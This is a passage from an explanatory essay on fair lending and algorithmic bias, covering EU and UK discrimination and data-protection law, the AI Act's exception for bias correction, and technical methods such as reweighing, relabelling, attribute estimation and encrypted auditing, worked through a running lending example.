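Direct and indirect discrimination are roughly the European counterparts of disparate treatment and disparate impact. Direct discrimination requires that the two people being compared are in a comparable situation. A decision-maker can justify indirect discrimination by showing that the rule serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

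Direct discrimination has no such general defence, only specific exceptions. For example, a job may genuinely require a person of one sex, and a women's refuge may turn men away. The exception for age is broader, since member states may allow employers to treat people differently by age for a legitimate aim, such as easing young people into work.

The lender's high-band policy would raise a question of indirect discrimination. EU law has no four-fifths ratio, so a court would judge for itself whether the disadvantage was large enough. The lender would answer that the bands predict repayment and that each middle-band loan loses money. But because the policy must be "necessary", a claimant could reply that another policy would protect the lender from defaults with less harm to B. This argument is much like the American search for a less discriminatory alternative.

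Approving B's middle-band applicants while refusing A's is direct discrimination on its face, because two people with the same credit record get different answers. It is harder to say whether choosing a proxy such as the district can also be direct discrimination. The lender's best hope would be the rule on positive action, which lets member states adopt measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to a protected ground. The rule is addressed to states, so the lender would first need a national law allowing its programme.

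The Court of Justice has limited positive action in a series of cases about women in public jobs. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a Bremen law that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule from another German state because a man could still be chosen for reasons specific to him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could give a university post to a less qualified candidate of the under-represented sex.

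A group-specific threshold fits poorly with this case law. It gives automatic priority without assessing the individual, as in *Kalanke*. If places are limited, it will often choose someone with a lower score over someone with a higher one, as in *Abrahamsson*. An employer that used the attribute only to break ties, and had a person review each tie, would face much less legal risk, but this approach would close very little of a large gap between groups.

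### Test-Achats and the price of insurance

Insurance is the clearest case of EU law forcing an industry to stop using an accurate predictor, in this case sex. Women live longer than men on average, so insurers used to charge them less for life cover and pay them smaller annuities. Young women had fewer and cheaper car accidents than young men, so they paid lower premiums.

Article 5(1) of the 2004 directive on sex discrimination in services required member states to end differences in individual premiums and benefits that resulted from using sex as a factor. Article 5(2) let a state permit proportionate differences if sex was a determining factor in assessing risk and the insurer had relevant and accurate statistics to prove it. Belgium used this exemption for life insurance. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, and two individuals challenged the Belgian law, and Belgium's constitutional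 court asked the Court of Justice whether the exemption was valid.

On 1 March 2011 the Court struck down Article 5(2), with effect from 21 December 2012. The directive treated men and women as comparable for insurance and aimed at equal premiums, yet the exemption let states depart from that aim indefinitely. The Court found that this conflicted with the Charter's ban on sex discrimination.

Insurers had a serious argument that men and women are not in comparable situations if their risks differ. The Court answered by relying on the directive's own premise, without addressing the statistics. Its adviser in the case, Advocate General Juliane Kokott, had gone further. She argued that sex is a proxy for things insurers find harder to measure, such as occupation, diet and driving habits, and that sex, like race, is inseparable from a person and outside their control. On her view, more accurate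 actuarial data would not have justified the exemption.

The European Commission then published guidelines that come close to separating training from prediction. Insurers may still collect customers' sex and use it for the whole portfolio, for example to set reserves or buy reinsurance, as long as this doesn't lead to different premiums for individuals. They may also keep using factors that correlate with sex if those are risk factors in their own right. The Commission's example was engine size, which motor insurers may use even though men tend to drive more powerful cars. Insurers may also average the two sexes' costs into a single price.

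### The AI Act's exception for correcting bias

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, including those for credit scoring and recruitment. A provider, meaning the company that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, must examine its data for bias and take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate it. Article 9 of the GDPR could make this impossible, so Article 10(5) of the AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use special category data where strictly necessary for the task.

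Article 10(5) was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but six days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced it with Article 4a. Article 4a already applies, while the duties on high-risk systems for credit and recruitment now start on 2 December 2027, so providers can begin looking for bias well before they have to.

Under Article 4a, a provider of a high-risk system may "exceptionally" use special category data to the extent strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It must meet six conditions on top of the GDPR's ordinary rules:

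- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical limits restrict re-use of the data, and the provider applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- The provider controls and documents access, and only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
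- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- The provider's records explain why it strictly needed this data and why other data would not have worked.

The article's second paragraph extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems, meaning the organisations that use them, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The same six conditions apply, and the bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The paragraph does not require anyone to look for bias.

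These conditions suit methods that need the attribute only temporarily. A lender could collect applicants' ethnicity, compare approval rates, reweight its training data or constrain the model's training, test the result and delete the records. Article 4a provides a legal ground for collecting this data, but the lender still has to persuade applicants to disclose their ethnicity. After deleting the records, it would have to collect the data again to check whether the gap in approval rates had returned as the mix of applicants changed.

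Article 4a might also cover reading the attribute for every live decision, but this is unclear. The text doesn't mention training, and "correction" could describe a group-specific threshold. The old provision was in an article about training, validation and testing data, while the new one is among the act's general provisions and includes deployers, who run finished systems. A lender could argue that Article 4a lets it read each applicant's ethnicity, apply the cut-off for that group and delete the record a second later.

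The stronger argument is that the article doesn't cover using the attribute at prediction time. Using it for every applicant for as long as the system runs is hard to call exceptional. The data must be deleted once the bias is corrected, but with group-specific thresholds the correction never ends. The lender would also need to link the attribute to a named applicant when making each decision, so pseudonymisation would protect little.

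The strict necessity requirement is the largest obstacle. In the running example, the lender can get past a ratio of 0.8 without knowing anyone's group by approving the high and middle bands for everybody. Selecting middle-band applicants from B would earn it 21 more, so the attribute is useful, but the extra earnings do not make using it strictly necessary.

Even if Article 4a is read generously, other laws could still restrict the use of protected attributes at prediction time. The article rests on the GDPR's exception for substantial public interest, so it might also satisfy Article 22(4). But the new consumer credit rules exclude special category data from the information a lender may use to assess creditworthiness, so a lender that used such data to set a cut-off would have to argue that the cut-off is not part of the assessment. Article 4a also leaves the equality directives unchanged,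 so permission to hold data on someone's ethnicity does not make it lawful to treat them differently because of it.

### Reactions, and the GDPR amendments still to come

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, reviewed the Commission's draft. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*, adopted on 20 January 2026, they supported the wider exception in principle. They accepted that handling sensitive data creates risks, but noted that uncorrected bias may harm far more people once a system is in use. They also agreed that no list of high-risk systems can include every system capable of serious harm.

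They criticized the draft for requiring only that the use of data be "necessary", and asked for the older standard of strict necessity. They wanted the permission for systems outside the high-risk list to apply only where the bias posed a sufficiently serious risk, and they asked for concrete examples. They also warned that the word "may" in the draft left it unclear whether companies had to act or could choose to.

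Lawmakers took up much of this. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament both restored the requirement of strict necessity, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The final text also rules out any new duty for companies outside the high-risk provider group, and a recital gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits and licences. But the text sets no threshold of seriousness for bias, and the harms it lists are broad.

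The EDPB and the Commission have also been preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. *A view from Brussels*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reported in 2026 that they would cover bias detection and include concrete examples. Ideally, they would also address the use of protected attributes in live decisions.

Civil society groups have objected to a separate proposal to amend the GDPR itself. The member states' negotiating position, settled on 21 October 2026, includes a new article that would let companies develop and operate AI systems with personal data on the basis of "legitimate interest", without asking for consent. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and any part of the text can change until the two sides agree.

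The Austrian privacy group noyb called the Council's text a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. In *AI* (2026), it argues that the article would cover people who have never been customers of an AI company and data they entered decades ago. It also dismisses the safeguards the Council added because they refer to duties that would apply anyway. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, was more positive about an earlier stage. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), it welcomed the Council's removal of several changes, including a redesign of Article 22. In a later statement, *The Digital Omnibus*, it warned that dangerous risks remained.

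The legitimate-interest article would mainly affect bias mitigation that uses sex or age. A developer already needs only an ordinary legal ground to use these attributes in training, and the new article would make that ground more secure. It would not lift the Article 9 ban on using race or religion.

The Commission also proposed a new exception to Article 9 for AI. According to a Council of the EU discussion paper, it would apply only where a company does not aim to process special category data but some remains in its systems anyway. A developer who corrects for ethnicity uses such data on purpose, so the exception would not apply and Article 4a would remain the developer's main route.

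### How the United Kingdom differs

The UK kept the GDPR in domestic law when it left the EU, but the AI Act, including Article 4a, is not part of UK law. UK organisations can instead rely on the Data Protection Act 2018, which lets them use data on race or ethnic origin, religious or philosophical belief, health and sexual orientation, without consent, to check whether groups enjoy equality of opportunity or treatment.

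Unlike Article 4a, the same provision expressly excludes using the data for "measures or decisions with respect to a particular data subject". Under this rule, a British lender may compare its approval rates by ethnicity but may not use an applicant's ethnicity to choose their cut-off. Whether the provision covers training a fairer model is less clear, because it refers to identifying inequality and keeping it under review, with a view to promoting equality. A person can also tell an organisation in writing to stop using their data in this way.

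The UK has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with provisions that generally allow significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards such as a right to human intervention. Stricter rules still apply to decisions based even partly on special category data, which need explicit consent or, broadly, a substantial public interest combined with either a contract or legal authority.

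Britain's Equality Act 2010 follows the European pattern and covers both work and services in a single statute. Its rules on age are looser in finance, where a lender may treat customers differently by age if any risk assessment that considers age uses relevant information from a source on which it is reasonable to rely. Sex-based insurance pricing did not return after Brexit because Parliament had already written the Test-Achats result into the Act.

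The UK gives decision-makers somewhat more freedom to take positive action. The Equality Act allows proportionate measures to overcome a disadvantage connected to a protected characteristic, and in 2020 the Supreme Court relied on this to uphold a housing charity's policy of reserving its homes for Orthodox Jews. The rule for recruitment is stricter. An employer may prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged group only if that candidate is as qualified as the other, and may not have a policy of doing so. Cheshire Police applied this rule broadly, treating all 127 candidates who had passed its interview stage as equally qualified. In 2019 an employment tribunal found that the force had discriminated against a white heterosexual man it had rejected.

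## The case for keeping the attribute out entirely

US and European law allow a developer some use of race or sex while building or testing a model, even where they forbid a lender to use those attributes when scoring an applicant. Some people object to this and think the developer should keep the attribute out of training as well as prediction, and ideally should never hold it. Few of them write about machine learning. Most of their arguments come from the American dispute over university admissions, and not all transfer easily to models.

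### Why blindness

The moral argument is that decision-makers should judge people as individuals, and that sorting them by race wrongs them whatever the motive. The Supreme Court (2023) wrote in the Harvard admissions case that "Eliminating racial discrimination means eliminating all of it." The majority also recalled *Korematsu*, the 1944 decision in which the Court applied its strictest test and still upheld the wartime internment of people of Japanese ancestry. If judges can get a case like that wrong, a flat ban looks safer than relying on them to weigh each racial classification carefully. The Court does not impose a flat ban, since it still allows race-based measures to remedy specific past discrimination and to prevent imminent violence in prisons.

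The Harvard case was about admissions officers who knew each applicant's race. The lawyer Stewart Baker extended the argument to training in *Stealth Quotas*, a 2022 post on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Baker imagines a university that trains a model on ten years of applications and the grades those students later earned. The model picks many Asian applicants, so the developer retrains it until it picks fewer. It still finds the strongest candidates within each group, but it passes over some people solely because of their race. Baker sees a method that uses race only in training as a quota that nobody can contest, because the developer adjusts the model before selling it. The university can't see how much accuracy it gave up, and the rejected applicants never learn why they lost.

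Baker was attacking a privacy bill in Congress. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Stealth Quotas Bite the Dust*, he reported that a new draft of the bill's successor had retreated on the issue. His argument assumes that the unadjusted model is accurate about what matters, which is not always true.

A ban is also easy to check, because an auditor can see whether a model takes race as an input by looking at its list of inputs. It is far harder to decide whether a developer's use of race was proportionate and when it should stop. If the developer used race only in training, it won't appear in that list, so the auditor would have to reconstruct how the model was built. That isn't necessary if the developer never held the attribute. The check doesn't catch everything, though, because the lender that approves high-band applicants only if they live in the west would pass it.

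The Federal Reserve Board kept lenders from asking about race outside the mortgage market, on the premise that data cannot be misused if it is never collected. *Awareness in Practice* (Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed, 2020) reports two further practical concerns. The Board expected voluntary collection to produce patchy data in inconsistent formats, and lenders warned that the question might discourage some minority applicants. Supporters of collection reasonably replied that mortgage lenders had been recording race for years and the predicted harm had not appeared.

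The federal government's racial categories are a better example of information being used beyond its original purpose. The government standardised them in the 1970s for its statistics and warned agencies not to use them to decide who was eligible for a programme. Universities copied them into their admissions preferences anyway, and Bernstein (2023) writes in *Students for Fair Admissions and the End of Racial Classification* that none has ever explained why.

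The categories are also crude. Justice Gorsuch, concurring in the Harvard case, pointed out that "Asian" covers about 60% of the world's population and that "White" includes Moroccans and Iranians. The University of North Carolina's lawyer could not tell the Court how the university classified applicants from Jordan or Egypt. One court refused to treat a person with a Mexican grandparent as Hispanic, while a federal agency accepted a Sephardic Jew whose ancestors had fled Spain centuries earlier. Preferences can miss the people they were meant for. Bernstein cites a 2004 report that immigrants, their children and, less often, students from mixed-race families made up almost two-thirds of Harvard's Black undergraduates.

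Mitigation methods can only equalise outcomes between groups recorded in the data. A lender could therefore approve equal shares of "Asian" and "White" applicants while refusing most South Asian applicants.

The obvious way to fix crude categories is to make them finer, but Gorsuch answers that discriminating by 60 categories is no more lawful than discriminating by six. That will persuade people who already object to classification, but it doesn't make crudeness a separate argument. Crudeness also has little force as an objection to using age, which a lender can record exactly. And crude categories can be useful evidence. Gorsuch himself relied on a trial court's finding that Harvard's policy led it to admit fewer Asian American students, which nobody could have established without the category "Asian".

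### What a developer can still do

The simplest method is to delete the attribute. This changes nothing for the lender, which still approves 60% of A and 30% of B. Deletion helps more when a model would otherwise rely on the attribute, but in the census experiment that Kamishima and colleagues described, removing sex only cut the gap from 34 points to 28.

A developer can also remove other features, as long as the reason is substantive. The lender can drop the district because it has no effect on repayment. If it dropped the district because most easterners belong to B, it would be acting on group membership, and it would need group data to know that they do.

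The Harvard case contains a real example of this approach. Students for Fair Admissions, the organisation that sued, submitted evidence that Harvard could nearly reproduce the racial mix of its classes without considering race if it stopped favouring the children of donors, alumni and faculty, and gave poorer applicants half the boost it gives recruited athletes. Those children and the athletes together made up less than 5% of applicants but around 30% of admitted students. According to Bernstein, Harvard acknowledged that ending several of these preferences would increase racial diversity, but argued that it should not have to. The evidence supports making decisions without race, but gives less support to keeping no record of it, because the organisation needed applicants' race to show that the alternative would work.

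Changing what the model predicts can do much more. US health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients with complex needs for extra help, and Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a typical one in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. The algorithm did not use race. It predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for illness, but health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients because Black patients have less access to care. Removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who get extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

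The manufacturer confirmed the bias on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a model that predicted a mixture of cost and health, with health measured by the number of active chronic conditions. This cut the bias by 86% on one measure. (The 46.5% describes a complete remedy, so it is not a result of the new model.)

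This is the strongest example in favor of blind methods, since the repaired model doesn't need anyone's race in training or at prediction. It also counters Baker, who assumes the unadjusted model is right, because an accurate forecast of cost was a poor guide to who was ill. But the researchers found the fault by comparing Black and white patients, which required race data. The method also helps only when the developer has chosen a poor target. The lender already predicts repayment, the outcome it cares about, so it has no better target to switch to.

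What the lender can do is loosen its rule for everyone. If it approves the middle band as well as the high band, it accepts 80% of A and 70% of B, and its profit falls from 90 to 60. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 10. The change does even more for equalized odds:

| | High band only: A | High band only: B | High and middle bands: A | High and middle bands: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, all applicants | 60% | 30% | 80% | 70% |
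| Approved, expected repayers | 75% | 45% | 92% | 85% |
| Approved, expected defaulters | 21% | 7.5% | 50% | 47.5% |

Borrowers bear some of the cost. The lender makes 300 extra loans and should expect 120 to fail, including 80 to borrowers in group B.

A blind lender can't be sure that loosening will narrow the gap, either. Had the middle band held 150 people from A and 50 from B, the same change would have approved 90% of A and 40% of B, widening the gap to 50 points. Loosening also requires room to accept more people. Harvard may get 60,000 applications for about 1,600 places, so it cannot simply admit the next band down.

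### Training for the worst-off group, without labels

A more technical approach protects groups that nobody has named. An ordinary model minimises its average error, so it can do badly on a small group if it does well on everyone else. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues applied to this problem in 2018, minimises the error under the worst reweighting of the training data:

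minimise over θ: the maximum over Q of E_Q[loss(θ)], subject to D(Q, P) ≤ r

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, P is the training data, and Q is a reweighted version of P. D measures how far Q departs from P, as the average of (weight − 1)². The developer chooses r.

Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on 900 people and 0.8 on 100 others, for an average of 0.17. With r = 1, the worst reweighting counts each of the 100 four times, which raises their share to 40% and the average loss to 0.38. Training then lowers this reweighted loss, mostly by improving predictions for the 100, whoever they are. The developer needs r of at least 1/α − 1 to let the reweighting focus entirely on a group that makes up a share α of the data, which is 9 for a group of 10%. Protecting small groups therefore means allowing extreme weights, and the highest losses may come from recording errors or from people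 who are just unpredictable.

Adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), from Preethi Lahoti and colleagues in 2020, tries to avoid chasing noise. It trains a second model, the adversary, to find regions of the data where the first model does badly:

minimise over θ, maximise over φ: Σ λᵢ · lossᵢ(θ), where λᵢ = 1 + n · f_φ(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σⱼ f_φ(xⱼ, yⱼ)

The adversary f_φ gives each of the n people a score between 0 and 1 based on their features x and outcome y, but never their group. Everyone keeps a weight of at least 1. Because the adversary relies on patterns in the features and outcomes, it can raise the weight of, say, young applicants who repaid, but it will have difficulty singling out one mistyped record.

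DRO and ARL both target prediction error, not the approval gap. In the lending example, the best possible predictions for the three bands are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Their average squared error is 0.144 in group A and 0.186 in group B, because more of B is in the bands where repayment is hard to predict. Reweighting cannot lower B's error, since the lender knows nothing beyond the band. DRO and ARL therefore could not improve these predictions, and would have no particular tendency to change the approval rates of 60% and 30%.

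Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023), in *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, compared 14 classifiers on four datasets, with ten runs each. They used sex as the protected attribute and measured fairness with a version of equalized odds. On three datasets, ARL matched methods that use the attribute. It was also one of four classifiers that performed consistently well overall, along with reweighing, a version of the reductions method and a classifier designed for noisy attributes. DRO was inaccurate on two datasets.

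Those results are a little weaker than they look. On the two datasets where ARL and DRO were both stable and fair, ordinary logistic regression was already roughly fair, so there was little to fix. On the employment data neither method achieved equalized odds. The measure also averages the signed gaps in true and false positive rates, so a gap in women's favour on one can cancel a gap against them on the other. Ghosh and colleagues caution that a developer has to test a method like ARL on data that include the attribute before relying on it, and again after release to notice if it gets worse.

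### Measuring a gap that nobody recorded

That caution leads to the main objection to blindness, which is that organisations "cannot address demographic disparities that they cannot see", as Bogen and colleagues write. This may not trouble a strict opponent of classification. Baker complains that regulators treat a disparity as a harm by definition, and anyone who agrees has less reason to measure disparities. Others have looked for ways to measure them without telling the decision-maker people's race, or at least without storing it in the decision-maker's records.

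#### Estimating race from surname and address

US regulators have used a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It starts with the racial make-up of people with a given surname and updates it with the person's address. With the lender's two groups:

P(B | surname, district) = P(B | surname) × P(district | B) ÷ [the same product for A + the same product for B]

Suppose 30% of people with an applicant's surname belong to B, and 80% of the lender's B applicants and 20% of its A applicants live in the east. If the applicant lives in the east, multiplying the surname probability for each group by the share of that group living there gives 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for B and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for A, so the probability of B is 0.24/0.38, or 63%. For someone with the same surname in the west, it is 0.06/0.62, or 10%. The calculation assumes that surname and district are unrelated within each group,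 which is false if, for example, recent immigrants have distinctive names and cluster in one area.

The best-known use of the method led to publicized mistakes. In 2013 regulators found that Ally Financial, a car lender, had overcharged more than 230,000 minority borrowers. Ally had no record of which customers were minorities, so the CFPB used the method to decide who should share an $80 million settlement, and some white borrowers received cheques. Bogen and colleagues add that the estimates may become less accurate as patterns of housing and marriage change.

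#### Estimating totals without labelling anyone

Measuring a gap takes only group totals, so errors about individuals matter less if they cancel out, but they often don't. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, 2021) discusses earlier work by Jiahao Chen and colleagues, who argued that assigning each person to their most likely group tends to exaggerate disparities. Chen and colleagues suggested counting each person fractionally, so that someone with an 80% chance of belonging to group B counts as 0.8 of a member. They showed that this helps if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that 80% of such people do belong to B.

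Fabris and colleagues propose quantification, which estimates how common a group is in a sample without trying to label each person accurately. One simple version corrects a guess for its known error rates. Among the lender's 450 approved applicants, 180 live in the east, or 40%. If a share p of the 450 belong to B, the expected share in the east is 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), and setting this equal to 0.4 gives p = 1/3, or 150 people. The same calculation for the refused applicants gives 350 people, so the estimated approval rate for B is 150 out of 500, which is the true rate.

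It is right only because of how this lender decides. The table compares the three estimates for the high-band rule and for a lender that approves everyone in the west and nobody in the east.

| Rule | True rates (A, B) | Guess group from district | Count people fractionally | Correct for error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the high band | 60%, 30% | 54%, 36% | 50%, 40% | 60%, 30% |
| Approve the west | 80%, 20% | 100%, 0% | 80%, 20% | 100%, 0% |

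The fractional count works when approval depends on the district and not otherwise on group. The correction works when easterners and westerners in the same group have the same chance of approval. Under the second rule, the correction's equation gives a negative number of approved people from B, which an estimator would round up to zero. Well-calibrated probabilities are therefore not enough. Real lending rules fall somewhere between the two rows.

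Fabris and colleagues tested six quantification methods under five kinds of difficulty, including samples of varying size and populations that shift over time, and found that the methods beat both older estimates. Two of the methods measured the gap precisely but were poor at guessing any one person's group, which makes them harder to abuse. Setting up the method still requires a sample of people whose true group is known.

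Bias mitigation can also use estimated groups. Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, fit a statistical model that divides people into hidden groups based on features thought to depend on the missing attribute. They then subtract the part of each feature that the estimated groups predict and train on the remainder. On three standard datasets, this substantially narrowed the gaps with a modest loss of accuracy.

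However, the hidden groups may not be the protected ones. One proposed way to choose between candidate groupings is to prefer the one with the smallest difference in outcomes, which could miss the real disparity. An opponent of classification would also object that the method sorts everyone by a guessed group.

#### Encrypting the attribute

*Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018) splits each person's attribute between the company and a regulator so that neither can read it. Suppose the company is a lender, applicants from group A have the code 0, those from B have the code 1, and all sums wrap round at 100. An applicant from B picks a random number, say 37, and sends it to the regulator, then sends 1 − 37, which wraps round to 64, to the lender. Neither number alone reveals the applicant's group, but together they add up to 101, which wraps round to 1, the code for B.

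If the lender and the regulator each add up their pieces for the approved applicants and then combine the two totals, they learn how many of those applicants belong to B but nothing about any one of them. The real system wraps around at 2⁶⁴, so it can handle large totals. Checking or training a model takes more elaborate steps, but the attribute stays split throughout.

On a laptop, checking a trained model took less than a second on each of five real datasets. Training took between one minute for 512 records and 111 minutes for 65,536, thousands of times slower than normal but still practical. The best of three training techniques stayed within 4% of the accuracy of the usual unencrypted method. But it did badly on a criminal justice dataset with seven protected attributes, where the model tended to give everyone the same negative prediction.

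The guarantee depends on the lender and the regulator following the procedure and not colluding. If they pooled their pieces, they could read everyone's group. Nobody can check whether an applicant answered truthfully, because nobody sees the answer. A lender could also have one model certified and use another. The system keeps a digital fingerprint of the certified model so that an applicant can have a decision checked against it, but this safeguard only works if somebody complains.

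Encrypting the attribute addresses the fear of misuse, but it doesn't answer Baker's objection if the company trains on the encrypted attribute, since training still adjusts the model to group totals. Using the encrypted attribute only to check a finished model fits blindness better.

#### Giving the data to a third party

Michael Veale and Reuben Binns proposed in 2017 that a trusted outside organisation could hold the attributes. The lender would send it the 1,000 decisions and get back two approval rates. Kilbertus and colleagues see two drawbacks. People have to trust the organisation to handle their data properly and protect it from hackers. A company that wants its model examined also has to reveal the model, which it may regard as a trade secret.

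Something similar has worked once on a large scale. In 2007, on instructions from Congress, the Federal Reserve Board studied credit scores and discrimination by matching a national sample of credit records to demographic data from the Social Security Administration. Bogen and colleagues note that this took significant government time and resources. A single car lender could hardly call on the same resources to check its own approvals.

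## The case for using the attribute in training only

An outside body that holds demographic data can tell a lender that its model approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B, but the lender still has to find a better model. Supporters of training-only methods think the developer may use group membership in that search, provided the finished model never receives it as an input. The finished model then applies the same rule to every new applicant, based on credit band and district.

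Using the attribute only in training also has a practical advantage, though lawyers disagree about its legal status. The developer needs the attribute only for past customers and can delete it when the model is finished, whereas a lender with group-specific thresholds has to ask every applicant for it.

### Methods built around the law

The research began with civil rights law. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination-aware data mining*, studied the decision rules that software extracts from past records. They showed that deleting the discriminatory attributes is not enough to prevent discrimination when background knowledge is available. A rule such as "refuse applicants from the east" doesn't mention group, but anyone who knows that 80% of easterners belong to B can infer that most of the people it refuses probably do too. In *Data mining for discrimination discovery* (2010),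 they automated this inference with procedures that combine extracted rules with outside data such as a census.

In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2012) assumed that a non-discriminatory classifier should ideally not use the protected attribute to make predictions. They gave two reasons. A classifier that uses the attribute may offset past discrimination with "reverse discrimination", for which the decision-maker can be legally accountable. They also thought it contradictory to base decisions on an attribute when the aim is to make decisions independent of it.

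Kamiran and Calders acknowledged that using the attribute only in training can reduce accuracy. The most accurate methods they found for narrowing a gap between groups, including a separate cut-off for each group, all used the attribute at prediction time. They treated those results as an upper limit that a training-only method could approach but not beat, since a model without the attribute has less information.

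Zafar and colleagues worked under the same constraint in *Fairness Constraints*, which aims to avoid both disparate treatment and disparate impact, and kept to it in their later method for equalising error rates.

### Reweighing and relabelling

An ordinary model trained on the lender's records learns that 360 people in A repaid and only 300 in B. Reweighing changes how much each record counts, so that group and repayment are no longer related. If they were unrelated, each group would contain 330 of the 660 repayers. Each record's weight is the share of people its combination of group and outcome would then have, divided by the share it has in the data:

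weight(group, outcome) = P(group) × P(outcome) ÷ P(group, outcome)

| | In the data | If unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 360 | 330 | 0.92 |
| A, defaulted | 140 | 170 | 1.21 |
| B, repaid | 300 | 330 | 1.10 |
| B, defaulted | 200 | 170 | 0.85 |

The developer then trains an attribute-blind model on band and district. The middle band in the east contains 20 people from A, of whom 12 repaid, and 160 from B, of whom 96 repaid. After weighting, the repayers count as 116.6 people and the defaulters as 64.1, so the model's score is 116.6 ÷ 180.7, or 0.65. The same calculation for every cell gives:

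| Band | True chance of repaying | Score in the east | Score in the west |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Middle | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Low | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

District has no effect on repayment, yet the model now scores easterners higher, because most of them belong to B. (Critics such as Lipton and colleagues argue that a blind model of this kind brings the attribute back through its proxies.)

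Reweighing changed the scores, but with a cut-off of 0.7 the lender still approves only the high band, and the gap is still 30 points. The method removed the 12-point difference in repayment from the training data, but it doesn't change the lender's cut-off, which falls where the groups differ most. If the lender also lowered its cut-off to 0.6, it would approve the middle-band easterners too, bringing approvals to 64% of A and 62% of B, for a profit of 72.

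*Achieving non-discrimination in prediction* (2017) proves that cleaning the training data cannot by itself ensure non-discriminatory predictions. When Agarwal and colleagues tested reweighing on held-out data, its accuracy was good for the size of the gap that remained between groups, but that gap was often substantial.

Relabelling, which Kamiran and Calders call "massaging", changes the recorded outcomes instead of the weights. The developer first trains an ordinary model to rank everyone by their chance of a good outcome. The number of records to change in each group is the gap in good-outcome rates times the sizes of the two groups, divided by the total number of records. For the lender this is 0.12 × 500 × 500 ÷ 1,000, or 30. The developer relabels the 30 highest-scoring defaulters in B as repayers and the 30 lowest-scoring repayers in A as defaulters, which leaves each group with 330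 repayers. Changing the records nearest the borderline keeps the loss of accuracy small.

In the lending example, all 30 demoted people come from A's low band. A model retrained on the bands alone would give the three bands scores of 0.93, 0.65 and 0.18, so again only the high band would score above 0.7.

Relabelling makes most sense when the records repeat somebody's biased judgment, as in Kamiran and Calders' example of an employment bureau whose client companies had favoured white men for senior jobs. Loan records, however, show whether people repaid. The 30 people from A did repay, so a developer who relabelled them would be training on outcomes known to be false. Even so, the proof about cleaned data supports relabelling in one respect, because it shows that a developer who wants a guarantee should modify only the outcomes.

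Some learning algorithms cannot take weights, so Kamiran and Calders also proposed duplicating some records and dropping others. Their preferential sampling method starts with the people closest to the borderline. They tested it on US census records, with sex as the protected attribute and high income as the favourable outcome, and withheld sex at prediction time. For a classifier that predicts from the outcomes of a person's seven nearest neighbours, preferential sampling reduced the gap between men and women in predicted high income from 17.93 percentage points to 0.11, with a modest loss of accuracy. Deleting sex alone barely changed a decision tree's gap, which was 16.48 points with sex included and 16.65 without it.

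Zafar and colleagues got a much worse result from the same technique. They applied preferential sampling to logistic regression and support vector machines on census and bank marketing data. It performed worst of the methods they compared, and the ratio of favourable rates never reached 80%. The choice of classifier is a likely reason, since Kamiran and Calders had already noticed that their methods work better with unstable models such as decision trees, whose predictions change a lot when a few records change. A developer who reweighs or resamples therefore has to measure the gap after training, because it can't be seen from the cleaned data alone.

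*Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) uses an evolutionary search instead of a formula to choose the sample weights, and reports that the benefit depends on which fairness measure the search optimises.

### Constraining the covariance

A developer could act on the decisions more directly by training the model under a limit on the gap in approval rates. But standard training methods cannot enforce this limit directly, because they need quantities that change smoothly with the model. An approval rate stays the same as the model changes slightly, then jumps when somebody crosses the line between refusal and approval.

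Zafar and colleagues replaced the approval rate with a smoother quantity, the distance between each person and the decision boundary. The distance is positive for people the model approves and negative for people it refuses. The method trains the model as usual, but keeps the covariance between group and distance within a limit c:

−c ≤ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄) × d(xᵢ) ≤ c

Only the constraint uses group membership, through zᵢ, which is 1 if person i belongs to A and 0 if they belong to B. The average of z is z̄, d(xᵢ) is the distance, and N is the number of people in the training data. If the groups are the same size, the covariance is a quarter of the difference between their average distances.

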